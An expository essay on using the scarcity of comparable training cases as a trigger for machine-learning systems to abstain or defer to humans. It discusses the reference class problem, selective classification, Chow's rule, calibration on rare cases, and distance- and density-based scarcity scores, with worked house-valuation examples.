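# Using the scarcity of comparable cases as a trigger for AI deference to humans

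## What it means to have few comparable cases

When an AI system predicts well, it is usually because the case resembles many others in its training data. One proposal for making such systems safer is therefore to have them estimate, before answering, how many past cases resemble the present one. The system answers if there are enough, and otherwise gives no answer or hands the case to a person.

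For example, a house valuation website can base its estimate for a three-bedroom terrace on several hundred recent sales, so the estimate will probably be decent. If someone enters a converted windmill, the site will still produce a figure unless its makers have prevented it, and that figure will look just as exact as the terrace's. Under the proposal, the site would detect that it has almost no records of windmill sales and refer the owner to a surveyor.

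Comparable cases are past cases with known outcomes that are similar enough to the present one to be evidence about it. A query's support is the amount of relevant data the system has for it, however that is measured. A scarcity score is any number meant to rise as support falls, and a scarcity trigger is a rule that makes the system hold back once the score passes a threshold. *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) distinguishes two ways of holding back. A system abstains when it gives no output, and it defers when it passes the case to a human expert, who then decides. Ruggieri and Pugnana point out that experts may have information the model lacks, such as the result of an extra medical test.

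### Comparable in what respect?

*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes statistical prediction as looking up all similar past cases, counting how often a treatment worked, and taking that percentage as one's confidence that it will work now. In the 1940s people still disputed whether this was legitimate. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular one does not necessarily have an 80% chance of reoffending, because the outcome depends on the causes at work in that person's life. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill answered the same objection in medicine by observing that if every patient were truly unique, a doctor's experience would be as useless as a statistician's tables. Hill was surely right, but one must still decide which past patients to count.

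Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A reference class is a group of past cases whose outcomes are used to estimate a probability for the present case, and any case belongs to many such groups. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) illustrates the problem with a puzzle called Gatecrashers. A thousand people attend a rodeo, and only ten of them have paid. Ten of those present are Boy Scouts, of whom nine paid, and three are Canadians, of whom two paid. Alfred, who is in the crowd, is a Canadian and a former Boy Scout. The probability that he failed to pay is .99 based on the whole crowd, .1 based on the Boy Scouts, and .33 based on the Canadians. The class that fits him best, Canadian former Boy Scouts, has no other members, so it provides no data.

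(Taken literally, the figures give Alfred away. Nine paying Scouts and two paying Canadians make eleven, but only ten people paid, so the two groups of payers must share a member, and that can only be Alfred. The slip is harmless: with twelve payers in place of ten the puzzle stands.)

A system has 999, nine, two or no comparable cases for Alfred, depending on who counts as similar. A trigger set to fire below fifty cases would let the system answer only if the similar people are "attendees". Somebody has to decide what counts as similar before any counting can start. Having a program measure distances between cases still involves that decision, because the distances depend on how the program represents the cases.

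*The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem* (Buchholz, 2023) traces the best-known rule for choosing a reference class to Hans Reichenbach, who advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. Narrowness and reliability conflict because every added condition leaves fewer cases. Taken to its limit, the preference for narrowness leaves a class of one, as happened in the sentencing of Charles Shonubi. He was arrested at a New York airport in 1991 with 427.7 grams of heroin and had made at least seven earlier smuggling trips, and his sentence depended on the total amount he had smuggled. The first estimate multiplied the last load by eight. That judgment did not stand because it lacked "specific evidence", and the next estimate drew on 117 Nigerian smugglers whom officers had caught at the same airport over the same period. Critics reasonably asked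 why the class was not all smugglers at that airport, or all Nigerian smugglers anywhere.

Candidate classes cannot always be ranked by narrowness. Men who weigh more than 80 kilograms and men with dark hair are both narrower classes than men, but neither is narrower than the other, a point Buchholz takes from the philosopher Alan Hájek. Narrowing any class far enough will empty it. Roth and Tolbert note that no members remain if they must be identical to the present individual in every way. Even thirty yes-or-no attributes allow more than a billion combinations, so most combinations will have no past case in any ordinary database. Whether a case has zero comparable cases therefore depends at least as much on how it is described as on the case itself.

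A system can just as easily count too many cases as comparable. Recht retells an example from the psychologist Paul Meehl in which a table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday the professor has a broken leg. There are plenty of past Fridays, so a scarcity score computed from the day of the week would be low and the trigger would not fire. The system can find that no past Friday is comparable only if its inputs include the broken leg.

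*Personalized Prediction By Learning Halfspace Reference Classes Under Well-Behaved Distribution* (2025) treats choosing a reference class as a learning problem. Given labeled examples and one individual, an algorithm has to find a group that contains the individual and in which the outcome is nearly always the same. The paper cites a result by Juba and Li that no efficient method exists once the permitted groups include conjunctions, such as "Canadian and former Boy Scout". Buchholz is more hopeful about deep neural networks, which can use a very large number of features and still predict well on new cases, and argues that in some settings they achieve both narrowness and reliability. Roth and Tolbert disagree, because networks of equal accuracy often give different predictions for the same individual. Their objection seems stronger for present purposes, because if one network puts Alfred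 at .2 and another at .8, good average accuracy doesn't help in choosing between them.

### One prediction and many

Roth and Tolbert do think the problem becomes tractable for a model that makes predictions about thousands of people. This is surprising, because a hospital's two equally accurate models of readmission risk might disagree about many patients if each rests on its own implicit choice of classes.

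In their argument, a model is consistent with a class if its average prediction over that class is within some tolerance ε of the average outcome. It is multicalibrated with respect to a collection of classes if it is consistent with every class in the collection. Suppose two models differ by more than ε on at least a fraction ε of patients. Split these patients into those for whom model A predicts the higher figure and those for whom model B does. At least one group contains a fraction ε/2 of all patients or more, and the two models' averages over that group differ by more than ε, so they cannot both match what actually happened. The procedure corrects whichever model is wrong, which lowers its squared error, and then checks for disagreement again. Since squared error cannot fall below zero, the process must eventually stop, at which point the two models nearly agree about nearly everyone.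 Leaving constant factors aside, Roth and Tolbert estimate that reaching agreement within 0.05 on 95% of cases, from a starting squared error of at most 0.1, takes roughly 800 rounds and 34,000 data points.

This is a good result, but it doesn't help Alfred, because two models that agree on 95% of patients may still differ widely on the other 5%, which can include all the rare cases. Making a model consistent with a class also takes more data the rarer the class is. If one patient in a million belongs to it, a hospital needs about a million records to expect a single relevant outcome. And consistency concerns averages, so even in a class with many cases it doesn't establish what is true of any one member. Roth and Tolbert accept this and don't claim to solve the individual problem. Conformal prediction, which gives each prediction a set of possible answers with a stated error rate, has a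 related limit. Without further assumptions, it can usefully guarantee that rate on average but not for every individual input.

Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, goes further and holds that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem". On this view, a probability is always the output of some method, and a method is useful if its predictions add up to the number of events that occur in the sets one cares about. The right reference class therefore depends on which sets those are. This should be enough for an insurer, who needs predictions to be accurate in total over many cases. But Höltgen also grants that for a few grave decisions, such as choosing a treatment for breast cancer, we can't expect predictions to be calibrated on so small a set, and suggests that more risk aversion may be sensible there. A scarcity trigger has the most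 appeal for these decisions.

### How little ten cases show

Suppose someone has settled what counts as similar, and the system has ten comparable cases, all of which went well. If the true failure rate is π and the cases are independent, the probability of ten successes in a row is (1 − π)^10. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of π at which that probability drops to 5%. For n cases without a failure, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives for small clinical trials.

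| Comparable cases, none a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Ten cases without a failure are too few to rule out a failure rate of about 26% at 95% confidence, though the true rate may well be a hundredth of that. No single number of cases is enough for every decision, so the threshold has to depend on how harmful a failure would be. Someone who can tolerate one failure in ten needs 29 cases without a failure, and someone who can tolerate only one in a hundred needs 299.

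For larger samples, 3/n is a close approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three. Drug-safety staff use it for side effects that nobody in a trial has had, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also applies to subgroups. The bound therefore depends on which class of cases is chosen. If a thousand patients take a drug and none has liver failure, the bound is 0.3%. But if only twenty of them were over eighty, the bound for a patient of eighty-five is 14%. The formula also assumes that all n cases share a single failure rate, which is close to assuming that they are comparable.

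### Other reasons to be unsure

A system can have good reason to be unsure even when it has enough comparable cases. Uncertainty is usually divided into two kinds, which *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates with a coin and a word. Uncertainty about how a fair coin will land is aleatoric, because no further information would help, short of perfect knowledge of the physics. Someone who knows no Swahili would also give even odds on whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but a dictionary would settle it. Uncertainty that more information would remove is epistemic.

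Having few comparable cases mainly creates epistemic uncertainty, which more cases would reduce. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) gives the example of an unfamiliar coin that one has flipped only a few times. A thousand more flips would show whether the coin is biased, but the next flip would still be uncertain. A single prediction can therefore involve uncertainty about both the coin's bias and the outcome of the flip, and only the uncertainty about bias shrinks with more flips.

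An outcome can be intrinsically uncertain even when data is plentiful. Hüllermeier and Waegeman quote a comparison of two weather forecasts, in which a forecaster may be quite certain that the chance of rain is 50%, while an estimate of 20% may be unreliable for lack of data. A system that holds back whenever its prediction is near fifty-fifty would suppress the better-supported 50% forecast and issue the 20% one. Ruggieri and Pugnana call holding back on close calls "ambiguity rejection" and holding back on inputs far from the training data "novelty rejection".

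An out-of-distribution input comes from a different source than the training data. Ruggieri and Pugnana cite a medical system that declines patients younger than those in its training group. Such cases call for a different kind of data, even though young patients are common and their illnesses need not be hard to diagnose. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this with a small construction. All training examples come from location 0, where the labels are coin flips. The query concerns location 1, where a hidden bit fixes the label, and nothing at location 0 depends on that bit. One example from location 1 removes the uncertainty, which no number of examples from location 0 can reduce. Young also considers the case where a small share η of the training data comes from location 1 and the labels there are noisy. More data then helps, but the amount required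 grows as 1/η, and a much smaller sample barely helps. A rare kind of case therefore differs in principle from an absent one, but a developer with a limited budget may be unable to tell them apart.

A question can be hard even when data is plentiful. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a straight line fitted to points that lie on a curve. Adding more points does not correct the line. Because every query has close neighbors, counting comparable cases would not reveal the error, and fixing it requires a better model.

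Whether that last error is aleatoric or epistemic depends on the definition, and Kirchhof and colleagues show that the definitions conflict even in toy examples. Suppose a learner has narrowed a coin's bias down to two possibilities, always heads or always tails. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if measured by disagreement between the remaining models, but close to zero if measured by how many models remain. A third definition, the closest to what support means here, measures how much training data lies near the query, and the example doesn't give enough information to apply it. Kirchhof and colleagues also report experiments by Mucsányi and others in which estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across a wide range of methods. A score labeled epistemic may therefore rise nearly as readily for a random outcome, such as a fair coin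 flip, as for an unfamiliar case, such as a windmill.

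## Selective classification: turning a score into a decision to abstain

To use a scarcity score, someone must decide how high it can go before the system abstains. The study of such decisions is called selective classification. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) defines a selective classifier as a pair of functions. The predictor produces an answer for every input, and the selection function g equals 1 if the system should give that answer and 0 if it should abstain. In practice, g compares a score with a threshold. The score is usually the model's confidence, meaning the probability it assigns to its own answer, but any score that ranks cases can be used, including a count of comparable cases.

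Two numbers describe the result. The answer rate, which the literature calls coverage, is the share of cases the system answers. Selective risk is the error rate among those cases. If a valuation site answers 800 of 1,000 owners and gets 40 of them wrong, its answer rate is 80% and its selective risk is 5%. A stricter threshold lowers the answer rate and, if the score helps predict errors, the selective risk as well. Plotting selective risk against answer rate for every threshold gives a curve, and a better score gives a lower curve.

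The curve can only go so low. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real systems with a hypothetical one whose score ranks every right answer above every wrong one. With such a score, a predictor that is right 90% of the time could answer 90% of cases without an error. Real systems fall short because some outcomes are unpredictable, the predictor is too simple, the score ranks cases in the wrong order, the test sample is small, or training was imperfect and the data has changed since. A better score mainly improves the ranking.

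### Chow's rule

The best point on the curve depends on how bad errors and abstentions are. Suppose an error has a loss of 1, a right answer has a loss of 0, and an abstention has a loss of c. If the most probable answer has probability p, giving it has an expected loss of 1 − p, so abstaining is better when 1 − p > c, or p < 1 − c. For example, if a surveyor costs a fifth as much as a wrong valuation, the site should answer only when it is at least 80% sure. When there are only two possible answers, the more probable one has a probability of at least one half, so abstaining is never better if c is above one half.

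This is Chow's rule. According to *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019), Chow derived it in 1957, both for a fixed abstention penalty and for a limit on how often the system may abstain. Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, give the general form, in which a system abstains when the expected loss of its best prediction exceeds the penalty for abstaining. As they point out, the classical version assumes that the true probabilities are known, or that there is enough data to estimate them with negligible error, but nobody has that much data about windmills.

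The cost c can be hard to set, as in Geifman and El-Yaniv's example of an autopilot that hands the car back to its driver. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes setting a target for selective risk instead and answering as many cases as possible within it. Ruggieri and Pugnana also list the reverse, which fixes the share of cases answered and minimizes selective risk. This would suit a clinic whose specialists can see only fifty referrals a day. If the probabilities are known, all these versions lead to a threshold on the expected error and differ only in where they set it.

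### Setting the threshold on held-out cases

Geifman and El-Yaniv's method chooses a confidence threshold that meets a risk target, using labelled calibration cases kept out of training. It sorts these cases by confidence, tries a threshold in the middle, and counts the errors among the cases the system would have answered. It then uses the exact binomial distribution to compute an upper bound on the true error rate. If the bound is under the target, the method tries a lower threshold, so that the system answers more cases. Otherwise it tries a higher one. Each step halves the range, so 5,000 calibration cases take thirteen tries. Because each try is another chance for the bound to fail by luck, the method divides the permitted probability of failure, δ, by the number of tries.

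When the answered cases contain no errors, the bound reduces to the formula for ten out of ten successes, with a smaller δ in place of 5%. Geifman and El-Yaniv set δ to 0.001. With thirteen tries, promising at most 1% error then requires at least 943 answered calibration cases, even if the system gets all of them right.

One test of the method used a network that sorts small photographs into ten categories and is right 93.5% of the time. With a target error rate of 1%, the network classified 78.6% of new photographs and got 0.92% of those wrong. With a target of 5%, it classified 96% and got 4.9% of those wrong.

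The guarantee holds for any score, though a system with a poor score will answer few cases. It holds only if future cases come from the same source as the calibration cases. It also applies to the average over all answered cases, so a site that appraises ten thousand terraced houses and one windmill can meet the guarantee while being badly wrong about the windmill.

### Ten homes in two orders

An invented example shows how the choice of score matters. A site has valued ten homes, and a valuation counts as right if it is within 10% of the eventual price.

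| Home | Model's confidence | Comparable sales | Valuation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terrace | 0.97 | 420 | right |
| City flat | 0.95 | 310 | right |
| Windmill | 0.93 | 2 | wrong |
| Semi-detached house | 0.91 | 260 | right |
| Bungalow | 0.88 | 90 | right |
| Houseboat | 0.84 | 6 | right |
| Flat above a shop | 0.72 | 150 | right |
| Run-down terrace | 0.66 | 380 | wrong |
| Terrace sold at auction | 0.58 | 340 | wrong |
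| Converted chapel | 0.55 | 4 | right |

Suppose the site may answer six of the ten. If it picks the six with the highest confidence, ending with the houseboat, it makes one error, the windmill, for a selective risk of 17%. If it picks the six with the most comparable sales, it leaves out the windmill but makes two errors, the run-down terrace and the auction sale. Its selective risk is then 33%, slightly worse than the 30% from answering all ten. Many terraces sell at auction, but their prices vary widely however many past sales there are.

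At an answer rate of 90% the order reverses. Abstaining on the least confident case removes the chapel and leaves three errors in nine answers, or 33%. Abstaining on the case with the fewest comparable sales removes the windmill instead and leaves two errors, or 22%, which is the best any score could do at that rate. The curves therefore cross, so comparing the scores at a single answer rate can mislead.

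On real data, ranking cases by confidence usually works better than ranking them by distance from the training data. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, tested a language model that classifies Amazon reviews. Averaged over all answer rates, selective risk was 12.2% with confidence, and 19.4% and 20.6% with two different distance measures. The best combination of confidence and distance reached 11.9%, but its distance part compared how near a review was to training cases the model had got right and to those it had got wrong, so it was not a plain scarcity score.

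They also tested an image classifier. Plain distance beat ordinary confidence only when the test set mixed photographs with sketches (7.2% against 8.2%, where lower is better). Even then, the gap between the network's two highest raw outputs, another measure of confidence, did better than either, at 5.9%. Scarcity alone is a poor substitute for confidence, but it is harder to say whether it adds anything to a good estimate of the chance of error.

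### Two estimates of 10%

Suppose the site puts the chance of error at 10% for each of two homes. One is a terrace, and the site got 100 of 1,000 comparable valuations wrong. The other is a windmill, for which the site has only one comparable case. It valued that one correctly, and the rest of the estimate comes from prior assumptions about unusual homes. It seems natural to be more reluctant to value the windmill.

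Chow's rule doesn't support this reluctance. The true chance of error, q, is unknown for both homes. For the terrace, it very probably lies between 8% and 12%. For the windmill, a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 9 is one reasonable description of the uncertainty. Its mean is 10%, but its middle 90% runs from 0.6% to 28%. The expected cost of answering is the average of q, which is 0.10 for both homes. The windmill's q could be much higher or much lower than 10%, but for a single decision these possibilities cancel out. If a surveyor costs 0.15, the site should answer both owners.

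Recent theory supports this. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) treats the uncertainty that bears on a final decision as the expected loss of the best available action, and the part that more data would remove as relevant to deciding what data to gather. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) derive the best score for several tasks that researchers often treat as interchangeable. The best score for minimizing selective risk is the total expected error, regardless of how much comes from noise and how much from ignorance. The best score for detecting inputs from another source is a ratio of two input densities, which does not depend on the predictor's errors.

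A scarcity trigger therefore needs its own justification. The argument above assumes that the probabilities are trustworthy, that nothing is learned for later decisions, and that only expected cost matters, and each of these assumptions can fail.

### When the estimate itself is less reliable

Models tend to be overconfident on unusual cases. In *Proximity-Informed Calibration for Deep Neural Networks*, Xiong, Deng and colleagues (2023) examined 504 image classifiers. They compared each model's accuracy on images that lay close to many others with its accuracy on images that lay far from most, matching the two groups so that the model was equally confident about both. The difference was statistically significant in over 80% of the models, which were generally less accurate on the isolated images. Temperature scaling, a common correction that rescales all of a model's confidences together,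 hardly helped.

Their small example shows how such a fault stays hidden. A model reports 70% confidence in every case, but it is right 50% of the time in a sparse region and 90% of the time in a dense one. If the regions are equally common, the model is right 70% of the time overall, so it passes the usual calibration check. Under Chow's rule with c = 0.4, the site would answer every case, even though it should abstain in the sparse region.

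Error estimates can also mislead when the system has no general tendency to overconfidence. Suppose the true chance of error is 20% for every rare kind of home, and the site estimates it from five past cases. About a third of the time, those five cases contain no errors (0.8^5 = 0.33), so the raw estimate is zero and the site answers. A threshold therefore selects the rare cases where the site's record looks better, by chance, than its true accuracy. With 1,000 past cases this would practically never happen. A correct prior would also prevent it by pulling the estimate back towards 20%, but there is little evidence for setting a prior about rare homes.

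This is the best reason for a scarcity trigger, partly because one can test whether cases with less support are wrong more often than other held-out cases with equal confidence. The argument also depends on whether the confidence is too high or too low. If the site were too cautious about windmills, the same reasoning would support answering more of those cases.

Given this finding, a system should first try to improve the probability, and abstain only if that fails. *Multiclass Local Calibration with the Jensen-Shannon Distance* (2025) proposes a method for this, which requires predicted probabilities to match the actual frequencies among similar cases. This limits the extra error in sparse regions, but the limit includes a term for sampling noise that grows as the number of examples falls. For two classes and 95% confidence, the term is about 0.05 with 1,000 examples and 0.47 with ten.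 An error of 0.47 in a probability is nearly as bad as having no estimate, so this method, like multicalibration, is weakest for rare cases.

### When the answer would teach something

An extra observation is worth more where there are few already. If the site sends the terrace to a surveyor and learns that its own valuation was wrong, its estimated error rate for terraces rises from 10% to 10.1%, which doesn't change its decision to value them. If it learns the same about the windmill, its estimated error rate for windmills rises to 18%, and with surveyors at 0.15 it should stop valuing windmills.

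*The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (Balsubramani, 2015) surveys a theory built on this idea, called "knows what it knows" learning. The learner sees the true label only when it abstains, so abstaining amounts to asking for the label. To learn the bias of a coin, it abstains on a fixed number of flips and then always predicts. To find the right rule among a finite number of candidates, it abstains whenever the remaining candidates disagree, and the label then rules out at least one of them. With 1,000 candidates, it therefore abstains at most 999 times and never makes a mistake. If it is allowed one mistake, the limit falls to about 63 abstentions.

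Whether the label is worth getting depends on how many similar cases will follow. Sending the windmill to a surveyor adds 0.05 to the expected loss compared with answering. If the surveyor reveals an error, which has a 10% chance of happening, the site can reduce its expected loss by about 0.03 on each later windmill by declining it. Counting only what this one label teaches, the site would need about sixteen more windmills to break even. Because windmills are rare, each label is very informative, but the site may not see sixteen more in a decade.

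Paplhám and colleagues found something similar in experiments on choosing which images to label. They used datasets in which several people had labelled every image, so they could calculate how much worse the model did on each image than the best possible predictor. Choosing the images with the largest shortfall generally improved the retrained model less than choosing by standard uncertainty scores, and on most of the datasets it did no better than choosing at random.

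The argument fails if the system would learn the outcome anyway, as a valuation site does when the home sells, or if nobody feeds the expert's answer back to it. The data must also be relevant. As in Young's example of the two locations, data on another thousand terraces would do very little to help the site value windmills.

Franc and Paplham propose abstaining when expected regret is too high. Expected regret is the extra loss a system can expect because it doesn't know the true distribution. This rule can behave quite differently from a scarcity trigger, because thin data causes little regret when more data would probably leave the answer unchanged. Suppose the question has only two answers, such as whether the windmill will fetch its asking price. Knowing q would change the site's answer only if q were above 50%, which has a probability of 0.2% under the beliefs described earlier. The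 expected regret is about 0.0002, so the site answers under this rule too.

### When someone is owed a guarantee

A low overall error rate can hide a high one in a small group. If 1% of homes are unusual and the site gets half of them wrong, but only 0.5% of the rest, its overall error rate is still just under 1%. *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints* (Kalan, Deng and Hamidi, 2026) therefore sets a separate error limit for each of two classes, such as sick and healthy patients, and looks for the rule that meets both limits with the fewest abstentions. Its basic method may exceed a limit slightly, by an amount that shrinks as examples of that class accumulate, so the assurance is weakest for a class with few examples.

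The same reasoning applies to kinds of case as well as classes. Suppose a regulator requires the site to show, with 95% confidence, that it errs on at most one in ten homes of any kind it values. A large enough record of past valuations can establish whether the site meets this requirement for terraces. For windmills, the site would need 29 past valuations without an error, and it has only one. An estimated error rate of 10% doesn't meet the requirement, because the estimate rests mostly on assumption and the regulator asked for evidence. The site must therefore abstain on windmills, even though answering has the lower expected cost.

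This holds where a law, a contract or a professional duty puts the burden of proof on the system's operator. It is weaker where the owner would knowingly accept the risk, because someone with an unusual home may well prefer a doubtful valuation to none. The reference class problem also returns, because the regulator has to define what counts as a kind of home. If the category is broad enough, such as "detached", the windmill passes easily.

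A similar argument applies without a regulator when many decisions rest on one estimate based on few cases. A hundred valuations at a true error rate of 10% will produce about ten errors, give or take three. If the error rate is as uncertain as the windmill's, the expected number is still ten, but there is roughly a one in twenty chance of 28 or more. Anyone who could not survive 28 errors has reason to abstain, though this is risk aversion and has to be defended as such.

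### Combining scarcity with confidence

The simplest combination is a veto, under which the system abstains if it has too few comparable cases, however confident it is. Suppose the site requires at least ten comparable sales before valuing any of the ten homes, and then answers in order of confidence. At an answer rate of 50% it makes no errors, whereas using confidence alone produces one error in five answers. But the veto also excludes the houseboat and the chapel, both of which the site had valued correctly. To reach 70%, the site has to answer for every remaining home, including the run-down terrace and the auction sale, and its selective risk is 29%, compared with 14% using confidence alone. A veto fits best where someone is owed evidence for the answer, because an answer that is right by luck doesn't meet that obligation.

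A weighted score lets high confidence make up for some lack of support. Heng and Soh found that the simplest way to set the weight was to balance the typical sizes of the two scores. Paplhám and colleagues prove that when selective risk and regret are both limited, the best score is a weighted sum of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, with at least as much weight on the epistemic part. This result requires the true values of both uncertainties. With the estimates that current methods provide, the gain is small. On the two datasets where separate estimates had most room to help, the best weighted sum came only 4% and 9% closer to the ideal than the best single estimate.

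The third option is to predict the error directly. Xiong and colleagues estimate the probability that an answer is right from the model's confidence and how close the case lies to others. In their example, the uniform 70% would become 50% in the sparse region and 90% in the dense one, and one can then apply Chow's rule to the corrected figures. The correction changes the order of cases, which matters because Rabanser and Papernot show that rescaling confidence alone barely changes it. This option seems best when the concern is unreliable estimates, since it weights scarcity by its measured effect on held-out cases. Those cases must include enough unusual ones, though. A site that has sold only two windmills has to use data from houseboats and chapels and assume that its errors on them are similar to its errors on windmills.

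## Measuring scarcity by distance and density

The last section gave a count of comparable sales for each of its ten homes, as if someone had searched the records by hand. A program usually calculates such a number from distances. It first computes an embedding of the query, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that a neural network produces from an input, typically just before its final answer. Inputs that the network processes in similar ways get similar embeddings. The program then finds the stored cases with the nearest embeddings and computes a scarcity score from their distances. The choice of network therefore largely determines which cases count as similar, and people often make that choice without considering unusual homes such as windmills.

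### From neighbors to a number

The simplest score is the distance to the k-th nearest stored case, r_k(x) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x_(k))‖, where φ(x) is the query's embedding and x_(k) is that case. If the site sets k to 10 and has sold only two windmills, at least eight of a windmill's ten nearest neighbors must be other kinds of home, so the distance will probably be large. With k at 1, a single stored windmill would make the query look well supported, even if that record were a typing error. The score assumes that a given distance means the same dissimilarity everywhere in the space and in every direction. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) sets k to 100 for photographs and searches only among training images that the classifier got right and that belong to the class it has just predicted.

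A kernel density estimate uses every stored case but gives less weight to distant ones. In its usual form, each case has the weight exp(−r²/2h²), where r is its distance from the query and h is a bandwidth that someone has to choose. The sum of the weights is a soft count of comparable cases. Dividing this count by n(2π)^(D/2)h^D, where n is the number of stored cases and D the number of dimensions, gives a density. An identical past case counts as 1 and a case at a distance of 3h counts as 0.011, so about ninety cases at that distance count as much as one identical case. If the bandwidth doubles, those ninety cases count as much as 29 identical ones.

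The kernel estimate assumes that one bandwidth suits the whole space, although terraces lie close together and unusual homes far apart. For a scarcity trigger the soft count is more useful than the density, because the density can be the same whether the site has stored a hundred sales or a million. (The effective sample size, which matters for calibration, is a different figure. It depends only on how unequal the weights are, and for those ninety cases it is ninety at either bandwidth.)

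Mahalanobis distance compares the query with a summary of each class rather than with individual neighbors. It equals √((φ(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ)), where μ is the class's average embedding and the covariance matrix Σ describes how much each number in the embedding varies and how the numbers vary together. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes the common version, in which the score depends on the distance to the nearest class.

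Suppose floor area and plot size have a correlation of 0.9. A house two standard deviations above average on both has a Mahalanobis distance of 2.1. An equally large house on a plot two standard deviations below average has a distance of 8.9. The two houses are equally far from the average in ordinary distance.

The formula assumes that each class forms a single oval cloud, as a Gaussian distribution does. If the class "detached" consists of bungalows and mansions, a house halfway between them will look typical even if the site has never sold a house like it. The formula also does not include the number of sales. Twenty sales give the same distance as twenty thousand if their averages and covariances agree, so distance alone is a poor measure of how much evidence there is.

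Shin and Kim checked the Gaussian assumption on the part of the embedding that their method uses. It held approximately for two of the image models, but others had far more extreme values than a Gaussian would produce. No single formula for the distribution's shape performed best on every model, but neighbor distance always ranked at or near the top.

A distance between embeddings measures scarcity only if it is measured from the query to past cases. In *Geometric Uncertainty for Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLMs*, Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2025) have a language model answer one question several times, embed the answers and measure the volume they span. This volume shows how much the answers vary, so a model that gives the same wrong answer every time would have a low score, however few relevant cases it had seen.

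### Similarity, distance and magnitude

Schmaltz (2025), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations*, combines a neighbor count, a distance and the model's confidence in one formula. A classifier normally converts its raw outputs into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each label's probability proportional to e^z, where z is that label's raw output. Schmaltz makes it proportional to (2 + q)^(d·z), where q counts supporting cases and d is larger when the query is nearer the training data. Increasing q or d shifts probability toward the label with the highest raw output.

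To find q, the program sorts the training cases by distance from the query and counts from the nearest, stopping before the first case that the model got wrong or gave a different label from the query. For example, if the model labels a film review positive, and it correctly labelled the three nearest training reviews positive but got the fourth wrong, q is 3 regardless of the reviews after that.

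The program measures how far the query is from its nearest training case, and does the same for each calibration case. The score d is the share of calibration cases with a larger distance than the query's, so d is 0.7 if 70% have a larger distance and 0 if none do. The program calculates this share separately for each true label and keeps the lowest result.

Suppose two labels have raw outputs of 2 and 0. Softmax gives the first label a probability of 0.88 regardless of the training data nearby. Schmaltz's formula gives that label a probability of (2 + q)^(2d) / ((2 + q)^(2d) + 1).

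| Matching neighbors (q) | Nearness (d) | Probability of the first label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.9996 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.98 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.69 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.50 |

When d is 0, every label gets the same probability, no matter how many neighbors agree. A q of 0 limits confidence less. If the raw outputs are 10 and 0 and d is 1, the first label gets a probability of 0.999 even with no supporting neighbors.

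Schmaltz therefore adds what amounts to a scarcity trigger. The method computes q′, the smaller of q and (2 + q)^p, where p is the probability of the predicted label, and answers only if q′ and p both pass a threshold. Since q′ is 0 whenever q is, the method never answers a query with no matching neighbor. To set the thresholds, it raises the minimum q′ step by step on the calibration cases until, for each true label, at least 95% of the remaining cases have a probability of 0.95 or more.

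For film reviews and the small language model Phi-3.5, the minimum q′ was 52.2, so the system answered only if the 53 nearest training reviews all matched. If each neighbor independently had a 95% chance of matching, all 53 would match only 7% of the time, and even at 99%, only 59% of the time.

So q does not measure support alone. The terrace sold at auction has 340 comparable sales, but its run of matches would soon break because auction prices vary so much, and the system would decline it along with the windmill. Declining both is right for avoiding errors, but someone who receives the two cases can't tell from q alone that more records would help with the windmill and probably not with the auction. They could distinguish the cases by looking at d.

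Schmaltz tested the method on new film reviews and then on social media posts, which differ from the reviews in subject, style and length. Schmaltz set each method to answer only when its confidence was at least 95%.

| Method, with Phi-3.5 | Film reviews: answered | Of those, right | Posts: answered | Of those, right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary softmax | 98% | 93% | 96% | 78% |
| Softmax after a small added network | 84% | 99% | about 10% | 85% |
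| Bayesian final layer | 82% | 99% | 7% | 94% |
| Schmaltz's trigger | 68% | 99% | under 2% | 100% |

On the posts, the trigger met its target by letting the model answer almost none of them. Ordinary softmax missed the target badly overall, but the unmodified model confidently called a quarter of the posts positive and was right in 99% of those cases. The trigger therefore withheld many correct answers, though a user without labels for the posts couldn't have known they were so reliable.

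With the larger model Mixtral, the Bayesian layer answered about 12% of the posts and got 96% of those right, while the trigger answered about 2% and got 95% right. But the trigger was more consistent across labels. Its "negative" verdicts were correct 95% of the time, compared with only 79% for the Bayesian layer.

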